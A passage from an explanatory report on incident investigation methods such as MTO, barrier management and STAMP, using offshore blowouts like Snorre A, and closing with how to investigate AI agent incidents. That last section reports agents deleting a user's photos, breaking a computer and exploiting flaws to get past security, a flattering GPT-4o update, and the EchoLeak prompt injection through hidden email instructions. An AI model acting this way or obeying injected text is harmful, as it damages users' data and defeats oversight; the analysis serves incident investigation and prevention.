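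The regulations also include the three-part view, in a slightly different form. Companies must know which barriers they have and what each barrier's technical, operational and organisational elements must achieve. In *Human factors in investigations and barrier management* (2014), Lauridsen, who led the Oseberg team, and Heggland explain that technical elements are equipment, operational elements are actions, and organisational elements are people with defined roles. When a crew opens pipework that contains oil or gas, for example, the valves are technical elements, testing the isolation is an operational element, and the technician responsible for the area is an organisational element.

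Under this scheme, the regulator treats procedures, work permits and management in general as influences on how well a barrier performs, not as barrier elements. In the earlier example of the ruined pump, the second technician would be an organisational element and his valve check an operational one, but the decision to cut the evening crew would only be an influence. "Organisational" has a narrower meaning here than in MTO. An investigator who lists the failed barrier elements still has to ask what weakened them.

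### Causes that lie between companies

Much offshore work involves several firms. An operator runs the field, a drilling contractor owns the rig, and suppliers provide equipment that another firm may have made. Milch and Laumann looked for causes of incidents in the relations between these firms. They started with 50 reports on offshore incidents from 2006 to 2016 and kept the 22 in which they could identify such a cause and link it to the incident. The regulator's teams wrote all but one of the 22 reports. Eight of the incidents could have become major accidents, and the other 14 were more limited accidents or near misses, such as dropped loads.

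| Cause between companies | Reports (of 22) | Near-major accidents | Other incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ensured that people had the right competence | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| Information did not pass between companies | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Roles and responsibilities were unclear | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Quality checks did not cover the joint work | 12 | 3 | 9 |

These numbers do not measure how common such causes are, because Milch and Laumann chose reports in which they could find them. In one case, a 2015 gas leak, a pipe broke after vibration. The valve supplier's workshop in Bergen and several of the operator's own units knew that other facilities had solved a similar problem by reversing the valves. Nobody told the contractor responsible for design and construction. Its representatives said that once an operator takes over a facility, the contractor hears about later problems only if a guarantee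 is involved. When the regulator's team asked who should have checked the final valve design, people repeatedly named another discipline, unit or company.

Before a 2016 well control incident, the planners met to discuss the risks of an unusual well design. They did not invite the suppliers of two valves meant to serve as barriers, and they missed the danger of using those valves in that design. In another case, an unsecured anchor damaged a rig's hull. Engineers had calculated the strength of the hull, anchor supports and winches separately, but nobody had checked whether the parts suited one another.

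Trust in a subcontractor can lead to missed checks, just as neglect can. One contractor hired a subcontractor for hot tapping, which means connecting a branch to a pipe that is still in use. The contractor knew the job was critical, but it skipped its normal technical follow-up because it had no expertise in hot tapping and had been pleased with the subcontractor's earlier work. A plug later came loose, and oil or gas leaked out.

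Only four of the 22 reports directly listed a cause that arose between companies. In most of the others, Milch and Laumann had to infer such causes from findings that the investigators had labelled organisational or operational. They point out that the MTO method does not specifically prompt investigators to look for causes between companies. Similarly, Bento's database and Forsmark's definition of a root cause normally leave out suppliers' faults.

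The method is probably not the only reason. The regulator looks for breaches of its rules, so asking who should have checked a valve soon becomes a question about blame. It also relies heavily on interviews, and a contractor's employee may fear the consequences for their employer. The method does not prevent investigators from following a cause from one company to another. Havtil investigated a 2004 incident involving a gas export pipeline at Jotun A and found barrier failures and weaknesses in ExxonMobil's handling of the incident, as well as barrier weaknesses at the pipeline company Gassco.

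### The Snorre A blowout

The gas blowout on Statoil's Snorre A platform shows how widely explanations of one event can differ. Snorre A floats in the North Sea, held in place by steel tethers. The well that blew out had been troublesome since the mid-1990s, with a stuck drillstring and a hole in its casing (the steel pipe that lines a well). Statoil found further damage in December 2003 and shut the well down. In November 2004 it decided to reuse part of the well to drill a new branch, which meant pulling pipe out of the existing well.

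Lindberg, in *Blowout on Snorre A*, an account from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, gives the sequence on 28 and 29 November:

1. **Afternoon:** The pipe acts like a piston as the crew pulls it out, and draws gas from the reservoir into the well.
2. **19:05:** The platform's managers call a crisis meeting. Detectors register gas immediately afterwards.
3. **19:42:** The gas reaches 60 per cent of the concentration at which it could explode.
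4. **20:58 to 22:05:** Helicopters reduce the number of people on board from 216 to 75.
5. **From 21:20:** More alarms sound, and staff see the sea "boiling" with gas under the platform. The crew triggers an emergency shutdown, which removes many ignition sources but also most of the power for the mud pumps.
6. **22:45:** The managers decide to restart the main generators.
7. **01:25:** Another helicopter leaves, and 35 people remain to fight the blowout.
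8. **04:00 onwards:** After several failed attempts, the crew mixes a heavier mud from the materials left on board.
9. **10:22:** The pressure in the well is zero. The mud tanks are almost empty.

Two barriers conflicted that evening. The shutdown protected the platform from a spark, but the crew needed power to pump mud into the well and stop the gas. The platform manager, Dag Lygre, and his colleagues had to risk either igniting the gas or letting it flow. A list of barriers that held or failed would not show this choice.

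Statoil (now Equinor) completed its first inquiry in January 2005 and announced that the direct cause was the suction (Equinor, 2005). The gas had then escaped through a worn section of casing into the rock and up to the seabed. Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* listed the underlying causes as inadequate planning, poor appreciation of the risk and "a failure to observe governing documentation". The headline reduced these causes to human error, although they don't limit the fault to the crew.

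The regulator's team identified 28 nonconformities. Only seven arose on the platform, while the other 21 arose during planning on land, the earliest more than a year before the blowout. The failures involved individuals and groups at several levels of Statoil and at the drilling contractor. They included poor risk assessment, too little involvement by managers and breaches of well barrier requirements. The team also praised the people who had stayed on board, whose efforts it considered crucial in preventing a bigger accident.

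A third inquiry examined why the planning had been so poor. Statoil commissioned it together with Studio Apertura, a research unit linked to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and based it on the two earlier reports. According to Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), Statoil had taken over the field from Norsk Hydro in January 2003 and integrated its staff too slowly and cautiously. Reorganisation had left responsibilities unclear while activity on the field was high. The Snorre organisation did not plan its work systematically and did not understand risky operations well enough. It had also not been receptive enough to professional objections and critical questions, which had weakened the safety barriers.

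Others traced the blowout to earlier causes. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blamed a culture of optimising business performance in which safety-critical work had become entangled. The platform's chief safety delegate, Anders Lothe, told a newspaper that Snorre A had been run too hard with too little maintenance, and that its two previous owners shared the blame.

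These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. A new rule for pulling pipe would deal with the suction, while better risk assessment would help with every complex well. If people had felt safe objecting to the plan, the poor risk assessment might have been exposed before work on the well began. In this respect, Snorre A supports Svenson's view that changes higher up have wider effects.

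It is less clear whether the case supports the MTO method. Milch and Laumann describe MTO as the regulator's usual method, but their study covers later reports. Lindberg does not name the method used in the regulator's inquiry, and Equinor's announcements do not name the one used in Statoil's two inquiries. We can safely say only that the regulator's inquiry and the later causal analysis went well beyond the crew and the equipment.

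### From Deepwater Horizon to Norwegian rules

On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and oil flowed for 87 days. In May 2010 Norway's regulator set up a team to work out what Norway should change. The team did not investigate the accident itself but read the investigations of others, including the US presidential commission. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (2014) describes the results.

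This study reviewed other people's inquiries and arranged the material under risk management, barrier management, and organisation and management. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF came closer to MTO in its own study of the accident (SINTEF, 2011). It charted eight failures in time order, from the cement that did not seal the well to the blowout preventer (the large valve assembly on top of a well) that did not close it, and attached underlying causes to them. Like Svenson's AEB chart, SINTEF's chart contains only failures.

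The most visible result was a change in technical standards. The regulator reviewed every standard cited in its regulations and identified two that had not been updated for many years, one on drilling facilities and one on well integrity. The Norwegian oil industry association made 14 specific proposals for them, and the standards body published revised versions of both. The revisions could incorporate lessons from Snorre A as well as from the American accident. In 2013 the regulator also proposed changes to its own rules, on subjects such as barriers, emergency preparedness and relief wells. It approved the uncontroversial changes that December and kept the others for further revision.

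Other work went slowly. Norwegian offshore standards are due for revision every five years, which means revising 16 a year, and a substantial backlog remained. In early 2014 the regulator was still waiting for results from an international project on the reliability of blowout preventers. Equipment for capping an out-of-control well had become available, but the regulator wanted companies to practise using it and suggested a full-scale test in Norwegian waters.

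The regulator had already made risk management, barriers and management its priorities before Deepwater Horizon, and the accident gave it reason to press harder on them. In its report, the regulator also asked why the industry had lost lessons from earlier events. Milch and Laumann give the example of the drilling contractor, which had a similar near accident four months before Deepwater Horizon and failed to pass on what it learned. Similarly, word of Davis-Besse never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

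### Whether the recommendations worked

Companies carried out many recommendations. After the Snorre A incident, Statoil reported that it had strengthened the Snorre organisation, trained staff in its governing documents, improved planning and risk assessment, and involved the field's managers in all operations. It also reviewed other parts of the company and found no similar weaknesses.

Six years after the Snorre A blowout, Statoil lost a well barrier for a long period on its Gullfaks C platform. Bud's Offshore Energy (2010), an industry blog, published the regulator's view that "only chance" had averted a blowout under the seabed, an explosion or both. The regulator had used the same words about Snorre A. According to Bellona's *Damning report on handling of near disaster on Norwegian oil platform* (2010), the regulator ordered Statoil to find out why it had not learned from the 2004 blowout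 and to put measures in place throughout the company. Bellona is an environmental group that was then calling for a police investigation. In this case the regulator left the full investigation to others, and the research company IRIS examined the underlying causes.

Statoil had later incidents at its Troll field. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway called one in October 2016 among the most serious well control incidents since Snorre A. Its technical details match the case in which planners had not invited the valve suppliers to their risk meeting. Poor risk assessment and the failure to use available expertise had thus appeared again, although the equipment and the sequence of events were different.

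In a more recent incident at Troll, gas escaped on the rig Deepsea Bollsta when a crew cut through casing. The regulator, Havtil, and the company, Equinor, reached very different conclusions about the well's barriers. Offshore's *Equinor ordered to address well control measures following North Sea Troll incident* reports that Havtil found 12 nonconformities and concluded that the crew had made the cut without functioning well control barriers. According to Offshore Technology, Equinor's investigators found that the gas came from a limited space behind the casing and that all barriers to the reservoir had remained intact. Both agreed that a wrongly calibrated instrument had failed to reveal the gas.

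Statoil was by far the most active operator in Norway and would have had more incidents than others even with average safety, so its four serious incidents do not show that it learned nothing. A fair judgement needs a rate, and the regulator publishes the number of well control incidents per 100 wells drilled. The trend worsened between 2008 and 2010, which prompted a study of causes. But this rate covers the whole industry, so it cannot be used to judge what any one investigation achieved.

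The regulator has asked whether companies' remedies match the causes they find. Lauridsen and Heggland describe a 2010 study that compared causes and measures in 42 investigation reports on oil and gas leaks from 2002 to 2009. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Causes and measures related to well control incidents in Norwegian petroleum activities* (2011) examined the same question for wells, using investigation and event reports and interviews with 33 people. One of its main conclusions was that companies needed to commit more strongly to technical measures. This conclusion is a useful corrective because investigators who trace a blowout to poor management may still need to recommend a better valve.

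Few organisations measured the effect of their remedies after matching them to causes. In Finland, neither the regulator nor the two operators had specific indicators of whether their investigations achieved their goals. In 2014, Norway's regulator still wanted companies to get better at finding out what their follow-up had achieved.

None of these studies compares accident or recurrence rates at plants that used MTO with rates at similar plants that used another method. The Finnish evaluation comes closest because it covers one MTO plant and one HPES plant, but it assesses their procedures and reports. Loviisa had no recurrence figure to compare with Olkiluoto's because it had not done a similar five-year review. The plants also differed in how much authority they gave the people who followed up investigations, which could easily matter more than the choice of chart.

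A proper comparison would need plants with similar equipment and workloads that reported events by the same rules. Bento's figures show that a new reporting rule can change the number of reported events within a single country. Norway's regulator had the same problem when it tried to compare offshore safety with other countries. Several of those countries recorded only more serious events, so most of the well control incidents and leaks in Norway's statistics fell outside the shared categories.

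## Studies of how investigators work and how methods compare

Researchers have studied what limits investigators' work, which causes they report and whether two investigators would classify the same accident alike, but have not compared accident rates under different methods. Much of this research is Swedish. Rollenhagen, who wrote a textbook on MTO, took part in several of the studies, so those studies are not the work of outsiders to the method.

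### Resources and experience

The largest of these studies, *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2010), surveyed 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services. The questionnaire covered training, resources, methods, beliefs about causes and the time spent on each phase of an investigation. The investigators thought they had rather few people to support the work. They made too little use of existing risk analyses and audits, and spent comparatively little time on recommendations, for which they also had little support. They differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as the dominant cause of accidents.

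Most respondents felt free from pressure to take an investigation in a particular direction. They also believed that carrying out an investigation improved safety regardless of the findings, but a questionnaire cannot test whether it does.

The student thesis *Människa – Teknik – Organisation ur ett utredningsperspektiv* is a much smaller study, based on semi-structured interviews with two long-serving investigators at the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority. This state body uses MTO as its general approach. Both investigators liked MTO because it gave them competence across disciplines. Their main complaint was that it lacks a structured procedure, so the quality of an investigation depends heavily on the investigator's own experience.

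The views of two people do not necessarily represent a whole authority, but Hollnagel and Speziali reached a similar judgement when they reviewed the method. They found MTO fairly easy to use but did not recommend it for novices, because analysts rely more on experience than on a well-defined set of categories to identify causes.

### What you look for is what you find

Hollnagel uses the phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" for the influence of method on results. Someone trained in root cause analysis can't start with a completely open mind, because they will tend to look for definite causes. Nor can someone who uses Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which pictures barriers as slices with holes that occasionally line up, because they will tend to look for latent conditions.

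In 2009 Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel studied the instructions in eight investigation manuals on what investigators should look for. They distinguished assumptions about how causes combine to produce an accident (the accident model) from assumptions about which kinds of factor count as causes (the scope). A manual can have a wide scope and still use a model in which causes follow one another in a simple chain.

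In *Olycksutredning och sedan?*, a summary of the results, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) report that the manuals covered people, technology, organisation and information, and included instructions to ask how these factors had arisen, for example through decisions higher up. The manuals' guidance was strong on analysis and report writing, but weaker and more varied on designing, introducing and following up remedies. The investigators in the survey also had little support for work on remedies.

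*Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) examines which causes investigators report in practice. It covers 35 railway accident reports that three Scandinavian investigation boards published in 2008 and 2009. Cedergren and Petersen picked out every statement of a contributing cause in the analysis sections and sorted these by level. Two of the boards consistently used formal methods, including MTO, while the third used no particular method.

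| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Average length in pages | 44 | 24 | 13 |
| Median number of causes per report | 78 | 33 | 6 |
| Causes in equipment, physical processes and staff actions | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Causes in the company and its management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Causes in regulation, government and relations between organisations | 4% | 5% | 3% |

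Cedergren and Petersen conclude that formal methods had a limited effect on which level received attention. If the manual had determined what investigators found, the proportions of causes at each level should have been different in board C's reports. They were much the same, although board C's reports were shorter and gave fewer causes.

The study offers another explanation, based on interviews with two people from each board. Most of the investigators had technical or operational backgrounds, for example as train drivers, maintenance staff or traffic operators. No board had more than four dedicated railway investigators, and none routinely used specialists in human factors or psychology. The investigators may therefore have looked for what they knew from their earlier jobs, regardless of the instructions in their manual. This is plausible but unproven, because the study had no board of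 psychologists or former managers for comparison. Counting statements also gives a decisive cause the same weight as a minor one.

### Why investigators do not fix everything they find

For *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010) interviewed 22 Swedish investigators from several sectors. They found many departures from the ideal of establishing the causes first and then recommending remedies for them, although many investigators believe they work this way. Most of the reasons for these departures were more like the organisational factors behind accidents than like faulty reasoning. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which a practical remedy was available.

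Hutchinson, in a summary published under the same title as the study, reports that investigators lacked time or specialist knowledge and had trouble reaching people outside their own company. Some managers disliked criticism, which made it harder to examine management's part in an accident. The stop rules varied widely. One investigator might stop after ticking off all the facts, another after going three steps up from the event, and another after finding about five things to fix.

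None of the 22 interviewees mentioned a poor method as a constraint. The methods may still be flawed, because investigators may be unaware of what their method leads them to overlook. But the interviews suggest that a better manual would leave many of the obstacles in place. They also affect how to interpret the survey, because an investigator who can't interview a supplier's staff, or who picks a remedy that has worked before, may sincerely report that nobody applied pressure.

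Recommendations then meet resistance from the people who have to carry them out. Lundberg and colleagues returned to the interviews, added three investigators from air traffic control, and identified four kinds of resistance:

- The organisation lacks money.
- It has money but gives safety a low priority.
- It does not follow even the minimum rules.
- It wants a better justification.

The investigators described 18 ways of dealing with this. Some kept the recommendation intact, for example by stating its cost, offering options at different prices, or repeating an expensive proposal in one investigation after another until the recipient changed its mind. Others weakened the recommendation, as in a road case where the investigators thought a 30 km/h limit was justified throughout a community but proposed it only for a shorter stretch because they did not expect drivers to accept more. Lundberg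 and colleagues point out that such choices also affect accident statistics, since causes that nobody investigates or fixes tend to disappear from them.

The Swedish air traffic company LFV has tried to expose these habits. *Identifying ‘Investigative Blind Spots’* (Woltjer, Lundberg and Josefsson, 2020) describes a method in which LFV's investigators attend two five-hour workshops and use a set of cards to discuss their own work. The cards cover the stop rule, the tendency of investigators to focus on what they themselves understand, and recommendations that would be uncomfortable for colleagues or the organisation. The investigators appreciated the exercise, but this does not show that their later investigations improved.

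Even when an organisation accepts a recommendation, its effect can be hard to trace. Ryding and Stenberg (2026), in *Statens haverikommissions brandutredningar och deras genomslagskraft*, surveyed the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's fire investigations and interviewed people in the field. Some recommendations had led to tangible change, and others were rejected early. It was often hard to link a recommendation to a real improvement in fire safety because the process took years and involved several organisations.

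### Two scales for choosing a method

In their 2008 review, Hollnagel and Speziali base the choice of method on the kind of system that had the accident. They start from *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies had become so complex that accidents were bound to happen.

The first scale is coupling, or how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another. A tightly coupled system has little slack and only one way to reach its goal, so a disturbance in one part spreads quickly. The second scale is tractability, or how fully someone can describe the system. A system is tractable if people know how it works, can describe it with few details, and can finish the description before the system changes. The normal work of a post office is tractable, but a maintenance shutdown at a nuclear plant and the work of a hospital emergency department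 are not.

Hollnagel and Speziali started with 21 methods, narrowed them to nine and placed these on the two scales:

| | Tractable systems | Intractable systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Loosely coupled** | Root cause analysis, AEB, HERA, HINT | None |
| **Tightly coupled** | MTO, Swiss cheese, CREAM | STAMP, FRAM |

HERA is a European method for human error in air traffic control, HINT is a Japanese descendant of HPES, and CREAM is Hollnagel's own method for analysing how people lose control of a situation. MTO can handle tight coupling because it combines events with latent conditions. But it relies on the analyst being able to describe the system, and it tends to treat causes one by one instead of in a larger context.

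A nuclear plant as a whole is tightly coupled and more or less intractable. Hollnagel and Speziali therefore think that an accident involving the whole plant's operation needs a method such as STAMP or FRAM, while a simpler method may be enough for an accident in a single component or subsystem. The Swedish regulator wrote in its foreword that most incidents the nuclear industry investigates are of the simpler kind, for which MTO is suitable.

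Investigators can place an accident on the scales by asking six questions. The first three concern tractability, and the others concern coupling:

1. Had something similar happened before?
2. Did the organisation have procedures ready for it?
3. Did people quickly bring it under control?
4. Did it stay within one clearly defined subsystem?
5. Were its consequences of a familiar kind?
6. Were they in proportion to the event that started it?

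Mostly positive answers suggest that a simpler method is enough. In the earlier example of the ruined pump, the damage stayed within the cooling system and the operator shut the process down within minutes, so MTO would be adequate.

These placements are expert judgements. Nobody had run the nine methods on the same accidents to see which explained them best, and one of the reviewers had created two of the nine, CREAM and FRAM. Rollenhagen (1999), in *A framework for assessment of organisational characteristics and their influences on safety*, had earlier called it "far from clear" how theories like Perrow's could help anyone assess an organisation. The six questions are a partial answer to this, though investigators must already have a rough idea of what happened when they start. The questions would at least make the choice of method deliberate, as Strömgren, Bergqvist and Andersson have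 the impression that investigators usually choose one without reflection or argument.

### STAMP and FRAM

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst identifies the constraints that should have kept the system safe, works out who or what was supposed to enforce each one, and then asks why the control or the feedback was inadequate. For the ruined pump, one constraint would be that nobody may mark pump B as ready while its inlet valve is closed. The control room operator was supposed to enforce this but had no feedback on the valve's position. Managers had cut the evening crew without feedback about the checks that depended on it. The method leads analysts to ask revealing questions about an organisation, but in 2008 Hollnagel and Speziali thought it took considerable effort, suited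 only experienced users and was still under development.

FRAM, the Functional Resonance Accident Model, assumes that accidents can arise when normal variations in work combine in unexpected ways. The analyst lists the functions that the system has to perform and describes each by its input, output, timing, control, preconditions and resources. The analyst then judges how much each function can vary, looks for ways the variations could reinforce one another, and finds something that would dampen them. At the plant, a short handover, a single signature and a small evening crew were all ordinary, and most jobs under these conditions ended well. On that Monday they combined to leave the valve closed. FRAM has no list of causes to choose from, so its users need extensive experience of the work and of human and organisational factors.

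Using FRAM to study normal work also leads investigators to ask why accidents don't happen more often. In group discussions that Lundberg and colleagues held with 32 participants in 2010, healthcare investigators described medicine packages that looked almost identical although one was ten times as strong as the other. Some staff ordered the two strengths from different suppliers so that the packages would look different. A conventional investigation after a mix-up would probably find the confusing packages and a skipped label check, but it could easily miss this ordering practice. A purchasing manager who didn't know about the practice could undo it by switching to one supplier.

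### Hindsight and agreement between analysts

Investigators know the outcome of an incident, which can make it seem more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments published in 1975. He gave people short written accounts of events, such as a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces, and told different groups different endings. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than people who had not been told one did, even when it was false. They were largely unaware of the effect and overestimated what they would have known without being told. Because the experiments used short written accounts, they do not show how strong the bias is in a real investigation.

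Some of the material in the railway reports is vulnerable to hindsight bias. About 75 per cent of the causes that Cedergren and Petersen identified were deviations or deficiencies, including informal judgements that a train driver should have made sure of something. An MTO change analysis encourages such judgements. In the pump example, "the seal is done" sounds like an incomplete handover only to someone who knows about the closed valve. Cedergren and Petersen want investigators to reconstruct the situation as the operator saw it, including time pressure, training and how well the rules matched the actual work.

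Another test of a method is whether different analysts reach the same result. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which comes from American aviation, ought to do well because it gives them a fixed set of categories on four levels:

- unsafe acts
- preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue
- unsafe supervision
- organisational influences, such as budget cuts

HFACS has been criticised for poor agreement between the people who use it, according to Winge, Kilskar and Johnsen (2023) in *A Guide for Identifying Human Factors in Accident Investigations*. They wrote the guide for Norway's petroleum regulator and judged HFACS too complicated for its mixed teams. They preferred a simpler model that covers what people did, how they understood the situation and which of 82 factors may have influenced them. They still recommend HFACS as a supplement, especially for analysing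 management. So although MTO has looser categories, replacing it with HFACS would not necessarily make analysts more consistent.

Coders can agree very closely when the task is narrow. Cedergren and Petersen had a second person code about a third of the railway reports. The two coders overlapped on 80 per cent of the statements they identified as causes, and they assigned 96 per cent of the shared ones to the same level. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.95, which means the coders disagreed about one-twentieth as much as chance would predict. But they had only three broad levels to choose from, and the investigators had already written the causes down, whereas an MTO team has to find causes in logs, equipment and interviews.

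A direct test would give the same raw evidence to several teams, some using MTO and others HFACS, and compare the causes they found and the categories they chose. Hollnagel and Speziali note that real accidents are very rarely investigated in more than one way, and that even then there is no obvious independent standard for judging the findings. The Snorre A blowout had three inquiries, but the third relied on the first two.

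### The dispute over root causes

Disagreement between analysts matters more if accidents don't always have a root cause that a careful enough investigator could find. Hollnagel and Speziali reject the idea that they do, and call the root cause "a philosophical rather than a scientific concept". On their view, an investigator chooses where to stop, as the team in the pump example had to.

They also see a logical error in the usual definition, which assumes that whatever would have prevented one past event will prevent similar events, however they arise. Suppose that pump B would have survived if a second technician had checked the valve. It does not follow that a second technician will prevent every dry run, because a blocked pipe could also cut off the pump's water.

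This argument is sound, but they go too far in saying that root cause analysis assumes a single cause for each outcome. The definition they quote allows for several "causal factor(s)", and Swedish plants recorded two or more causes for most events. An article from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, goes further and says that causal reasoning is insufficient for modern process plants. But STAMP, one of the main alternatives, has its own causal model, based on feedback and control.

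People who still use the term "root cause" have a practical reason. The British workplace safety regulator's guidance, HSE's *Human factors in accident investigations*, calls finding the "underlying (or latent, root) causes" the key to preventing similar accidents. At the Swedish Transport Agency, *RCA ur ett MTO-perspektiv* (Svensson, 2023) taught aviation companies to do root cause analysis with MTO. The agency's inspectors had found that companies did not dig deep enough, asked "why" too seldom and looked at separate parts instead of the whole system. If such a company were told that root causes are only a choice, it could use that as an excuse to stop investigating once it reached the technician.

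The staffing cut is a fact, and calling it the "root" adds a judgement about where the company should act. The choice is not arbitrary, because a team can defend it by explaining what the remedy would prevent and who has the power to introduce it.

Investigators can also look for deeper causes without using the term "root cause". *Methodology*, from the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA), sets out seven stages that move from "local safety problems" in the sequence of events, through barriers and contributing factors, to "systemic safety problems". In the case of the ruined pump, the closed valve would be a local safety problem, the missing second technician a contributing factor, and the practice of cutting posts without reviewing safety checks a systemic safety problem. The team would still have to judge how important each was, but would not have to name one as the root cause.

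## Where an AI agent fits among human, technical and organisational causes

Engineers devised MTO for plants in which people make decisions and equipment works or fails. An AI agent does not fit this division well. A company builds, tests and sells it, as it would a pump, but the agent also reads a situation, chooses what to do and acts, as a technician would. In the earlier example, a woman asked an agent to free up space on her laptop and it deleted her family photographs. Every command worked, but the agent chose the wrong files.

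Lawmakers have described AI systems both as products and as actors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition of each kind. The EU's AI Act refers to an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", in terms that suit a product. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, treats the model more like an actor by including cases in which it "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer.

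### Three ways to classify an agent

An investigator who treats the agent as technology will look for a defect, such as a bad update or a weak filter. This is often worthwhile, since developers can repair software. But the investigator may not ask what the agent knew about the task, or whether its instructions conflicted. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), much AI safety research similarly aims to make components more reliable, although safety also depends on people, organisations and incentives.

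Treating the agent as mere equipment can also shift blame to the nearest person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants judged mistakes where it was unclear how two teammates shared responsibility. They held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined being that human. The proposed explanation is that people see an AI as constrained and therefore a less plausible moral agent. An investigator with the same tendency might conclude that the woman should have checked the list of files.

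Treating the agent like a human operator helps investigators ask better questions about its instructions and information, but the comparison can mislead. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) discusses the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, in which agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security. He notes that people would call a colleague who did this unreasonable. An investigator who asks what a sensible employee would have done may therefore never consider that an agent might do it. The comparison also hides the scale of the problem, because a weakness in a model is present wherever the model runs, whereas a technician's lapse affects one shift.

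Investigators may also stop looking for causes once they have identified who carried out the harmful act. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged an imagined case in which one party told another to make money and the second decided independently to hack banks. They assigned more causality and blame to the hacker, whether it was the human or the AI. Trained investigators working on real incidents may do better.

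With a fourth category, "agent", investigators would not have to classify the agent as human or technical, and could more easily count incidents in which an agent's choice mattered. But they could easily assign a cause to that category and stop investigating, as they once did with "human error". Only developers, users and the companies that deploy agents can change anything, and a separate category would draw attention away from them.

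Investigators do not need a fourth category for AI agents, because the event-and-cause chart does not require them to classify the events in its top row. They can write "Agent deletes photo folder" there, just as they would write "Evening technician signs the work order", and explain the agent's choice by placing human, technical and organisational causes beneath it.

### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

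*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides a detailed list of possible explanations. They adapted human factors methods to agents and divided causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. In their account, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the causes closest to the incident.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, training feedback and learning methods. They also include the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its user and tools. A fault in any of these can cause many incidents of the same kind. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South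 Africa in unrelated conversations.

Faults that arise in training can be much harder to trace. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent. The task may be vague, or the system prompt and the user's request may conflict. Tools may be faulty, insecure or more powerful than the task requires. Information may be missing or false, or may contain a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network, walked away and forgot about it. The agent went on to change the computer's system until the machine was unusable.

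Cognitive errors are flaws in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with an agent that adds payments to a website:

- **Observation:** it overlooks a payment route that already exists in the code.
- **Understanding:** it does not realise that subscriptions require repeated billing.
- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details, although a safer one is available.
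- **Action:** it leaves out the code for handling errors.

Here, "cognitive" describes observable flaws in behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. The categories can overlap. For example, a badly specified reward, the signal that determines which behaviour training reinforces, can count as a system factor or as a poorly defined task. Ezell and colleagues recommend choosing the category that best helps to identify a remedy.

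They also list the evidence that investigators need to test each kind of cause:

| Evidence | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and scaffolding logs | Yes | – | – |
| User's prompts and outside information, such as web pages | – | Yes | – |
| Model's written reasoning, outputs and actions, with times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | – | – |
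| Model version, settings and access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool versions, permissions, condition and errors | – | Yes | – |

Cognitive errors have the fewest sources of evidence. If the company did not keep the model's written reasoning, the transcript shows only what the agent did. Even when the reasoning is available, it does not always match the process that produced the action.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that the scaffolding had stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed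 them anyway. To find out, they would need the logs and the model's reasoning. An MTO team would also want to know who had approved Copilot's access to outside email and confidential files, and what tests had been done before the approval.

### The framework compared with the MTO checklist

The table matches the ten headings of Bento's checklist, as Sklet lists them, with the closest entries in the framework for agents. The last column gives examples of human decisions that an MTO team would also examine.

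| MTO heading | Closest entries for agents | Decisions by managers and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | None | Who approved the release, and under what pressure |
| Work organisation | None | How many agents each person supervises |
| Work practice | Errors in observation and action | Whether staff check the agent's work |
| Management of work | Vague or conflicting tasks, limits on time and resources | Who assigned the task and planned its supervision |
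| Change procedures | None, though change logs count as evidence | Who tests an update before release |
| Ergonomics and technology | Faults in scaffolding and tools | Whether anyone can watch the agent and stop it |
| Communication | Missing, vague or false information | Whether warnings reached the right team |
| Instructions and procedures | System prompt | What staff must do before they grant access |
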